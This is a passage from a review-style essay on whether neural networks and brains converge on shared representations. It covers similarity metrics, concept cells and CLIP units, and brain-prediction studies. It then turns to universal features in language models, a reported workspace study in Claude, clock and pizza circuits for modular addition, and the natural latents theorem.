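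The models' width could explain part of both figures. Their layers have more units than there were problems, and the Gaussian formula gives a chance score of about 0.72 for 2,048 units and 800 problems. But neighbour overlap, which width doesn't inflate, showed the same pattern. With five neighbours per problem, it was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones. The overlap expected by chance is 5/799, or about 0.006.

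The untrained models therefore did agree, and a permutation test would confirm it. They agreed most likely because they all received the same text. Even a network with random weights tends to produce similar activity for similar inputs, so two problems that share many words will produce similar activity in all of them. The problems also came from four tests with different styles, which makes it easy for any network to group them in the same way.

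Usama and Chang's comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that learning drives models apart, which is the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. The hypothesis predicts that trained models become more alike as they improve, and that could be true even if training first replaces a crude agreement about wording with something more useful and more varied. The comparison does show that a high score between two text models is little evidence about learning unless it exceeds the score for untrained models of the same design. This problem affects the picture–caption experiment less, because a photograph and a sentence share no wording. An untrained image model and an untrained language model should therefore agree only about as often as chance predicts, though this is worth checking.

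They also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. This is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because if agreement came from representing the same reality accurately, it should be greatest where the models succeed. Mathematics did fit that expectation, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematical problems allow fewer correct methods, which is close to the argument that demanding tasks leave fewer possible representations. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

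### What the shared structure stands for

Even if better measurements removed all these doubts, agreement between models would still not determine what they represent, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Dogs normally cause a certain state in someone's brain, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. But the person clearly has made a mistake, so something other than the causes must determine what the state represents.

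Similarity scores have the same problem, because they depend only on which inputs go with which patterns of activity. An image model that groups photographs by fur and a language model that groups captions by the word "dog" could have closely matching tables of similarities, although neither represents dogs. This objection applies mainly to the strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, since models could share statistics about their observations whatever those statistics represent.

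One influential answer to Fodor is that a state represents what it is *for*. If evolution preserved a state because it helped animals respond to dogs, the state represents dogs, and when a horse triggers it, it misrepresents the horse. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows such functions to come from learning as well as evolution, so an artificial network could have them. On his view, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which similarity scores don't measure.

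Researchers can test whether a model uses a shared structure by removing it and seeing what the model can no longer do. Usama and Chang tried this with information about whether a model would answer a problem correctly. A simple classifier trained on one model's activity predicted another model's success with 66 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Deleting the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. This suggests that the models made little use of the information, though there may not have been much to delete. A better test would remove a structure with an obvious use, such as one that separates dogs from other animals in both an image model and a language model.

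## Concepts in language models and in human brains

A structure that separates dogs from other animals looks more like a concept if it also responds to the word "dog". Some neurons in the human brain respond to both pictures and names. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. The recordings came from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where their seizures began. One neuron fired at many different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all at other faces, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. In 2009 the group reported neurons that also responded to a person's spoken name.

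### Concept cells and CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported similar units in CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. One unit in the part of CLIP that processes pictures responded to people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider".

Quiroga's group could show each patient only about a hundred pictures in a session, so nobody knows what else the Aniston neuron would have responded to. In a later test, it also fired in response to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. Goh and colleagues could search huge collections of pictures for whatever excited a unit, and for some units they labelled hundreds of pictures by hand. They too found that units could respond to associated people. For example, a unit for Donald Trump also responded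 to Mike Pence, though more weakly.

The cells and the units probably do different jobs. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe fire about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, which is later than visual cortex needs to recognise it, and people with damage there can still recognise faces they learned long ago. The cells therefore seem to serve memory more than recognition. CLIP's units help match pictures with captions, and they can lead it to mistake a written name for the thing itself, which a literate person would not do. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

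CLIP is trained to match pictures with their names, so it would probably develop units that respond to both whether or not natural abstractions exist. This similarity to human brains is therefore only weak evidence for natural abstractions.

### How people and models sort objects

A broader comparison starts from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Researchers look for a list of non-negative numbers x for each object that would explain the choices. If the objects are i, j and k, the probability that i and j remain as the similar pair is

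exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

If the three products are 2, 1 and 0, the probability is about 0.67. Each position in the list is a dimension, and people can usually say what the objects with high values on it have in common.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) gave this task to a language model that received the objects in words and a multimodal model that received pictures. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. The choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places.

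These results are based on the models' answers. Because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about which things are alike, they could reproduce human judgements without relying on the same dimensions for anything else. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by studying an image classifier and calculating its "choices" from its internal activity. The network had dimensions for kinds of object as well as for shape, colour and texture, but visual properties dominated, whereas meaning dominated in people. Some of its dimensions seemed to have the same content as human ones, but an image-by-image comparison showed substantial differences.

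This is compatible with the finding that the dimensions most widely shared among 162 vision models mostly correspond to kinds of object, because a network can share those dimensions with other networks and still weight them less than people do.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

In 2021 Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues reported that the best language models could predict nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of people reading sentences. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that such figures depended heavily on how researchers divided their data into training and test sets. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so sentences that a person reads one after another produce similar signals. If a random split puts one sentence in the training set and the next in the test set, a regression can score well simply because the two were read close together. On data split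 this way, a variable that encoded only closeness in time predicted the signal better than the language models did. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for much of what the models still predicted.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, one group found that the match rises with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But larger models also have more units for a regression to combine. When another group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, improved the match by an average of 6 per cent in a study of 25 models, but a study that controlled for size found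 no significant benefit.

The review's conclusion that its 25 studies support the Platonic hypothesis seems too generous. The hypothesis predicts a benefit from scale, but that benefit is least certain in the studies with the strictest controls. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the finding that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, although the larger training sets improved text prediction.

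This last result suggests that next-word prediction is not what models and brains have in common. So does the location of the best-matching layers, which are usually in the middle of the model and not at the end, where it produces its prediction. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* attributes the match to abstraction of meaning. Its main measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because two numbers can locate any point on it. In language and speech models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where the models build complex features of meaning, and it strongly predicts how well a layer explains both fMRI and recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. This relationship develops during training.

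As with the navigation networks and the mouse recordings, more varied activity might simply give the regression more patterns to combine. One experiment with the language and speech models provides partial evidence against this explanation. Training the models further to predict brain activity raised both their intrinsic dimension and the amount of meaning in their representations. Extra patterns alone would not explain the increase in meaning. A stronger test would be to enrich a model's meaning while holding its dimension fixed and see whether its match with the brain improves.

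Language models can also predict the brain's responses to pictures. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers gave a language model captions that other people had written for the photographs, and used its representations of the captions to predict activity in visual cortex. Whole captions worked better than lists of the objects in the scene, so the match depends partly on how the objects relate to one another. The researchers also trained image networks to produce the caption's representation from the photograph alone. These networks predicted brain activity better than many networks trained on far more data.

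*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of comparison with macaques and found that language models predicted activity in the monkeys' visual cortex in much the same pattern as in people's. The match in people may therefore not be a result of language shaping how they see. The captions apparently describe something that a primate's visual system picks out without language, though people decided what to mention.

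### Do features recur between language models?

If the world favours certain concepts, they should also appear in language models that start from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 models with the same design and training text but different random starting weights. They recorded the activity of every neuron (a unit in the model) over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others.

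With tens of thousands of candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly good best match. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation after a random rotation had mixed the neurons within each layer of the other copy. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) met this threshold, compared with about 4 per cent in the small version.

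Many of the universal neurons respond mostly to the form of a text, not to concepts. Some fire on words that begin with a particular letter, some on whatever follows a comma, and some according to position in the text. Others respond to something closer to a concept. One, for example, is active throughout medical writing.

These percentages leave out features that a model spreads over many neurons. To find those, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few directions at a time, much as Olshausen and Field's program rebuilt photographs from a few patterns. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature.

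Features found in this way recur across models more often than neurons do. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features between different language models by how similarly they responded to text, and found that the matched features were also arranged similarly, especially in the middle layers. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that most features in a transformer, the standard design for language models, had similar counterparts in Mamba, a model with a quite different design.

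However, sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them several times on the same layer, changing only the random start, and with a large autoencoder only about 30 per cent of the features recurred. Two models could therefore share far more features than such a comparison finds. The variation also makes it less certain that the features are the model's own units of meaning rather than just one convenient way of dividing up its activity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) got more consistent results with a different design, reaching an average similarity of 0.80 between runs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Until researchers settle on a method, they cannot give a single percentage for how many features language models share.

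### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic reported a resemblance between language models and human brains in how they organise concepts. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Information outside the workspace remains unconscious.

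To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers asked which internal directions dispose the model to produce a given word, either immediately or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activity at layer ℓ and token t. They calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

which gives the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the last layer, at the same token or any later one t′. The average covers 1,000 texts, so that it captures a general disposition instead of what happens in one context. Combined with the model's final step, which turns activity into scores for tokens, J gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the set of patterns that a few of these directions can make up the "J-space".

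The researchers had selected the directions for their connection to speech, but found that the model also used them for silent reasoning. In one test, Claude had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2 without writing the answer. The directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active in successive layers. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model as it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for the passage's language, Claude answered French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The replacement affected the model's reports and flexible inferences, but not its routine predictions.

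Three structural findings resemble the theory's workspace. First, the directions carry abstract content only in the middle of the model, from a little over a third of the way through until shortly before the end. Second, their capacity is limited. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in activity. The number of separate ideas is probably smaller than 25, since only about six words from a list of unrelated ones were present at any moment. Third, later parts of the model respond to the directions unusually strongly. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified them about ten times as much as random directions.

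This is evidence about what concepts do inside the model, which the similarity scores in earlier comparisons did not provide. In a further test, which could easily have failed, the researchers split Claude's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder outside it. Swapping the J-space part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same strength.

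Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study and published their responses with it, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution on which brains and machines converge when they need to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. But they expect the brain's workspace to depend on specialised neurons with long fibres, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in ordinary units. They also note that loops between brain regions sustain the brain's workspace, while activity in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token.

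Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations but aren't convinced that these form a single workspace, because they might influence later processing through several unrelated mechanisms. The researchers also point out that the method selects directions with large effects on what follows, so it is less surprising that those directions are widely broadcast. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory but not of every detail about its structure.

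The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, a critique Anthropic didn't invite, objects to the study's underlying method. It calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness and argues that none of the study's many controls addresses this problem. The Anthropic team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, although Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. The experiments on reasoning would still be informative even if the J-space had nothing to do with consciousness.

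The study's most important limitation as evidence of convergence is that it compares Claude with a theory of the brain, not with brain recordings. Neuroscientists dispute the theory, and the researchers knew which properties they were looking for. Nanda offers a more mundane explanation for some of the resemblance. If many parts of a model need the same intermediate result, it is efficient to store it in one consistent form that all of them can use, as programmers do when they divide code into modules. That would be convergence on a way of organising information, but not necessarily on the same concepts.

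The J-space can't show whether the concepts are human ones, because the method finds only directions that correspond to tokens in the model's vocabulary, which are words or parts of words. It would miss a concept with no human word, and it does appear to miss something. In the early part of the workspace, some directions from a sparse autoencoder received even more amplification than the J-space's own. The researchers take this to mean that single words only approximate the model's real workspace.

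### Concepts copied from people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write in terms of their own concepts. A model may need those concepts to predict the text well, even if they describe the world poorly.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a mathematical version of this. They suppose that a set of hidden concepts generates all text, both the passage x that a model has read and the word that comes next. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible combinations of concepts, they prove that a model trained on enough text to predict the next word will represent the passage approximately as

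f(x) ≈ A [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where A is a table of weights and b is a constant. The representation therefore depends on how probable each combination of concepts is, given the passage. The result requires several conditions, including that a text almost completely reveals the concepts behind it.

The theorem supports the view that language models learn human concepts, but only because it assumes that such concepts produced the text. The theorem applies equally to astrology. Writers on astrology consistently attribute certain traits to Scorpios, so a model needs a variable for Scorpio and its associations to predict their writing. Two models trained separately on such writing should both learn this variable, and might match the brain activity of people who read horoscopes, even if the stars don't influence anyone's character.

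Copying probably doesn't fully explain the match. Nobody labels a language model's internal variables, and what people write depends partly on what the world is like. The macaque results suggest that at least some of the structure in captions reflects what another primate sees. But if copying alone would almost guarantee a match, finding one hardly favours natural abstractions over copying.

Researchers can weaken the confound by training models on data that contain no descriptions. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model that saw chess games only as lists of moves, yet developed an internal map of the board and an estimate of the players' skill. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its internal activity encoded many concepts that human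 players use, such as threats and the balance of material. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) also extracted concepts that they could not find in human games, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. So a model can develop human concepts that it never encountered, along with others that people had missed. However, chess is a human invention, and its rules fix the pieces and the goal in advance.

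Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded to known biological concepts. The features covered 143 concepts in all, including binding sites and structural motifs. Evolution produced the sequences, and the model receives no text about what proteins do, so it can't have copied these concepts from human descriptions. However, biologists defined some of the concepts by comparing the same kinds of sequence, so the agreement between the model and biologists is not fully independent.

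Neither example involves everyday concepts such as dogs, cups or doors. Footage that nobody framed would also allow a direct test of these, especially if it included sound and touch but no captions. An easier test could use text. Languages divide up colours and family relationships differently, so researchers could train separate models on languages that disagree about a distinction. If the models only copy the distinctions in their training text, each should follow its own language. If the structure of the world favours one way of drawing the distinction, the models should agree even where their languages do not.

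## Whether shared circuits imply shared concepts

Researchers have much better evidence that networks and brains share edge detectors than that they share concepts such as "dog" or "door". One could argue from shared detectors to shared concepts as follows. Two systems have matching circuits at an early stage, so they must be carrying out the same computation. Because they have different parts and learned in different ways, that computation must reflect the structure of the data. The data also have structure at larger scales, so both systems should eventually learn the same categories, including those that people have names for.

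Each step in the argument from shared circuits to shared concepts can fail. Matching circuits can serve different purposes, different circuits can perform the same computation, and a system can respond correctly to dogs without having a single variable that represents them.

### Four kinds of universality

Gurnee and colleagues, who compared five copies of GPT-2, distinguish four ways in which networks can be universal. Functional universality means they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and algorithmic universality means they do so by the same steps. Representational universality is the extent to which their internal activity contains the same information. Implementation universality means individual parts, such as neurons, do the same specialised job in each network.

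Two systems can compute the same function with different algorithms. For example, one program can put a list in alphabetical order by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by sorting each half and merging the results. Systems can also share an algorithm but implement it differently. Flies and mice both detect motion by comparing neighbouring points with a delay, but they produce the delay in different cells. Two networks may also contain the same information and still follow different steps, because a network can contain information that it hardly uses.

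The argument from circuits to concepts infers representational and algorithmic universality at a late stage of processing from implementation universality at an early one. But a network that classifies dog breeds and one that recognises kinds of room can have nearly identical edge filters and use them to build quite different variables.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. The task is small enough that researchers can work out most of what a network does to solve it, and it has led to the best-known dispute about whether networks share algorithms.

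In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually began by placing the numbers on a circle, with the number a at angle 2πka/59 for some whole number k, so consecutive numbers may be several places apart. Zhong and colleagues found two methods for computing the sum from this circle.

The "clock" method, which Neel Nanda and others had already described, adds the two angles. Its score for each possible answer c is

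cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply coordinates, since cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. A transformer's attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the input influences the others, can do this multiplication.

The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)].

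All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network only has to determine which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This requires absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs. However, it can't distinguish between the sums of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre, which belongs to every slice. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When the researchers left a pizza network only its main circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent when they left it three.

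The extra factor in the pizza formula makes the score of the correct answer depend on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured how irrelevant this distance was on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. Which method a network learned depended on its width and how much attention it could use, with sharp transitions between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others didn't place the numbers on circles at all. If small changes in design can produce different algorithms for such a simple task, the universality of circuits looks doubtful, whether or not shared circuits imply shared concepts.

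### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a theorem that identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

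Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way. But a unit tuned to one frequency is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and this set serves as a rough version of a list. The network adds up the evidence from several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer units in every architecture they tried closely fitted

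cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ),

where n is the modulus, f is the unit's frequency, and φ and ψ are shifts. The networks usually stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the units with these curves, though later layers of transformers needed additional terms.

This description also yields a prediction. If m is the number of frequencies, chosen at random, the correct answer will beat every rival by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

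m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of one-tenth with 90 per cent probability when n is 59, and eleven are enough when n is 59,000. The number of frequencies that trained networks learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, except in the simplest design. That design has one hidden layer and no learned embedding, and it learns every available frequency (29 when n is 59). McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number to a handful.

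In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers re-examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and analysed the input to each group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the pairs of numbers formed the same filled disc. The supposed clock was therefore adding points as the pizza does, and the researchers conclude that the pure clock doesn't occur naturally. A different design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. The researchers treat the disc as a flattened torus and say that these networks are no longer a counterexample to universality.

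Whether that settles the matter depends partly on how much two networks can differ and still count as running the same algorithm. Any two correct networks match if the description is abstract enough, because they compute the same function. The approximate remainder theorem is more informative than such a description, since it predicted how the number of frequencies would grow. But a disc and a torus are different shapes, and measurements of the final scores still distinguish the original clock network from the pizza network, so the two networks may diverge after the layer where their geometry matches.

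Networks trained on modular addition differ less in how they represent the numbers than in how they compute with them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which such networks arranged the numbers in a circle. Classifiers often place their categories equally far apart, which would take 58 dimensions for 59 answers, but these networks use two because the numbers form a cycle. So networks whose circuits differ in detail can still share the central variable of a task, much as differently built networks share fixed points. However, modular addition has an exact rule that the circle expresses perfectly, and no such rule sets the boundary between dogs and wolves.

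### When different circuits are the same mechanism

Researchers can also mistake noise in their methods for a difference between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied language models on a simple copying task, in which the model had to produce D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They used a program that removes connections one by one and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They ran it three times on each of five models under each of five conditions that differed in how common the tokens were, which gave them 75 circuits.

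The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one kind of token worked for the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs under the same condition found different connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference.

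The results also depended on how the researchers scored a circuit. If they kept every outgoing connection from each selected component, rather than only the selected ones, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to explain a behaviour because the test includes connections that aren't part of it. Different wiring diagrams in two models are thus weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms, and researchers should swap parts between conditions before concluding that the mechanisms are the same or different.

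### Same output, tangled internals

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance brings better internal organisation. They compared networks that produce the same picture, some evolved through an open-ended search and others trained by gradient descent, and found that the evolved networks had much more orderly internals. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which a network handles one thing through several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" ones, in which those pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent.

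Suppose two programs draw the same face. One has a variable for eye size that controls both eyes, while the other stores each eye separately and mixes the left one up with the mouth. Nobody could tell the programs apart from the drawing, but changing one number would enlarge both eyes in the first and distort the left eye and mouth in the second. Only the first has anything like a concept of an eye. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention.

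Most comparisons between networks and brains use ordinary inputs without interventions, so they could miss this difference. The experiment that replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude was more informative because it intervened on the network. But a network that has to produce only one picture has little need for reusable parts, and gradient descent doesn't always produce tangled representations. The modular-addition networks also learned by gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights, and their units are orderly enough for a short formula to describe them.

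### When one agent's concepts determine another's

None of these experiments explains why two learners should have the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses this question with a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different latents. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas.

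Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

It satisfies *redundancy* if either part is enough to determine it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, because it can be measured from any reasonably large portion of the gas and, apart from this shared temperature, the detailed motions in distant portions are unrelated.

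Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice can recover her latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee must hold for that choice too, so X₁ must determine her latent. The same argument applies to X₂.

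### A thousand tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times without knowing p, the probability of heads. The tosses are then informative about one another, because 400 heads in the first 500 suggest that most of the rest will be heads too. But p satisfies mediation, because for someone who knows p, the first half provides no further information about the second.

Either half also gives a good estimate of p. The typical error from 500 tosses is

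√[p(1 − p)/500],

which is about 0.02 for a roughly fair coin. Redundancy therefore holds approximately, but it can't hold exactly, because no finite number of tosses determines every decimal place of p. Alice could round p to the nearest tenth, which either half would usually reveal, but the halves would then still share a little information about where p lies within that tenth.

Suppose Bob remembers the first 500 tosses in order and doesn't think about bias at all. His latent satisfies mediation, and Alice's estimate is a function of it, since he only has to count the heads. But nobody could reconstruct his list from her estimate. The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, unless his is natural too, in which case each determines the other.

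Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler latent, whether heads or tails came up more often. They consider two batches of 1,000 tosses and treat every bias as equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side won in the first, where the result of a single fair toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. In general, if ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ the error in redundancy, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most

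ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Here ε₁ is zero, so the limit is about 0.12 bits. Any latent that fully explains the connection between the two batches must therefore nearly determine which side won.

### What the theorem leaves open

Many pairs of things have no useful natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is the same in both parts and accounts for everything they have in common. The heights of two sisters are related, but neither height exactly determines any shared factor, so no variable meets both conditions. How often things in the everyday world come close to meeting these conditions is an empirical question.

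Their theorem also doesn't establish that training produces natural latents, though they give an intuitive argument that it often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so storing it helps a system with limited capacity between its observations and its predictions. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which makes it useful to a system that must work with missing inputs. This argument is plausible, but a proof would have to cover the learning process, including how much data and computation it takes to find such a variable.

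Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, had already identified the lack of such a proof as a gap in earlier versions of the theory. They also objected that the theory described information without considering how a system encodes it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob scrambles a variable with such a function, the result still contains everything Alice needs, but no one could translate it in a reasonable time. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation, because it guarantees that a function exists but not that anyone can compute it.

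Jenner and colleagues also objected that natural abstractions depend on how one divides up a system. Suppose two particles are both near position +1 or both near −1. Knowing one particle's position is then enough to roughly locate the other. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint, which is near +1 or −1, and its separation, which is near zero in either case. Knowing one of these doesn't help predict the other, so the redundancy has disappeared.

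Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because things mostly interact with their neighbours and an animal's senses don't blend the states of distant places. One of the critics remained doubtful, because describing many particles by their centre of mass is reasonable and involves all of them at once. The 2025 paper handles the problem by assuming that the two agents agree on at least one way of dividing up what they observe, which seems safe for two cameras in the same room but is less obviously true of an image model and a language model.

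Wentworth accepted several of the other criticisms, including the one about encoding. He also agreed that earlier theorems dealt with infinite limits, whereas useful abstractions exist at ordinary distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing beside it but has no detectable effect in another galaxy. The new theorem handles this better because it allows for approximation and applies to finite examples such as the coin. Jenner and colleagues also objected that a hypothesis Wentworth considered mainly empirical had received no major experimental test. He answered that he had run simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, and was trying to reach the right theory quickly rather than build a defensible case for it.

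The theory also doesn't explain why a package of information should divide into particular concepts. Jenner and colleagues describe a gear whose speed and temperature are both recoverable from any small piece of it. A system could track speed and temperature separately, or track two different mixtures of them. Either pair determines the other, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too, even though only speed and temperature are human concepts.

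### What the experiments have measured

The comparisons between networks and brains fit the theorem only loosely.

| What the theorem involves | Closest existing measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems assign the same probabilities to the same observations | Similar accuracy on a shared task | Image classifiers predict labels, not one part of a scene from another |
| Each latent accounts for all the dependence between two parts | None of the network–brain comparisons | A test of what dependence remains once the latent is known |
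| Either part reveals Alice's latent | Neurons and CLIP units that respond to both a picture and a name | A test on separate parts of the same scene |
| Alice's latent is a function of Bob's | Regression from one network to another, or to a brain | Regression is usually linear, and the theorem allows any function |

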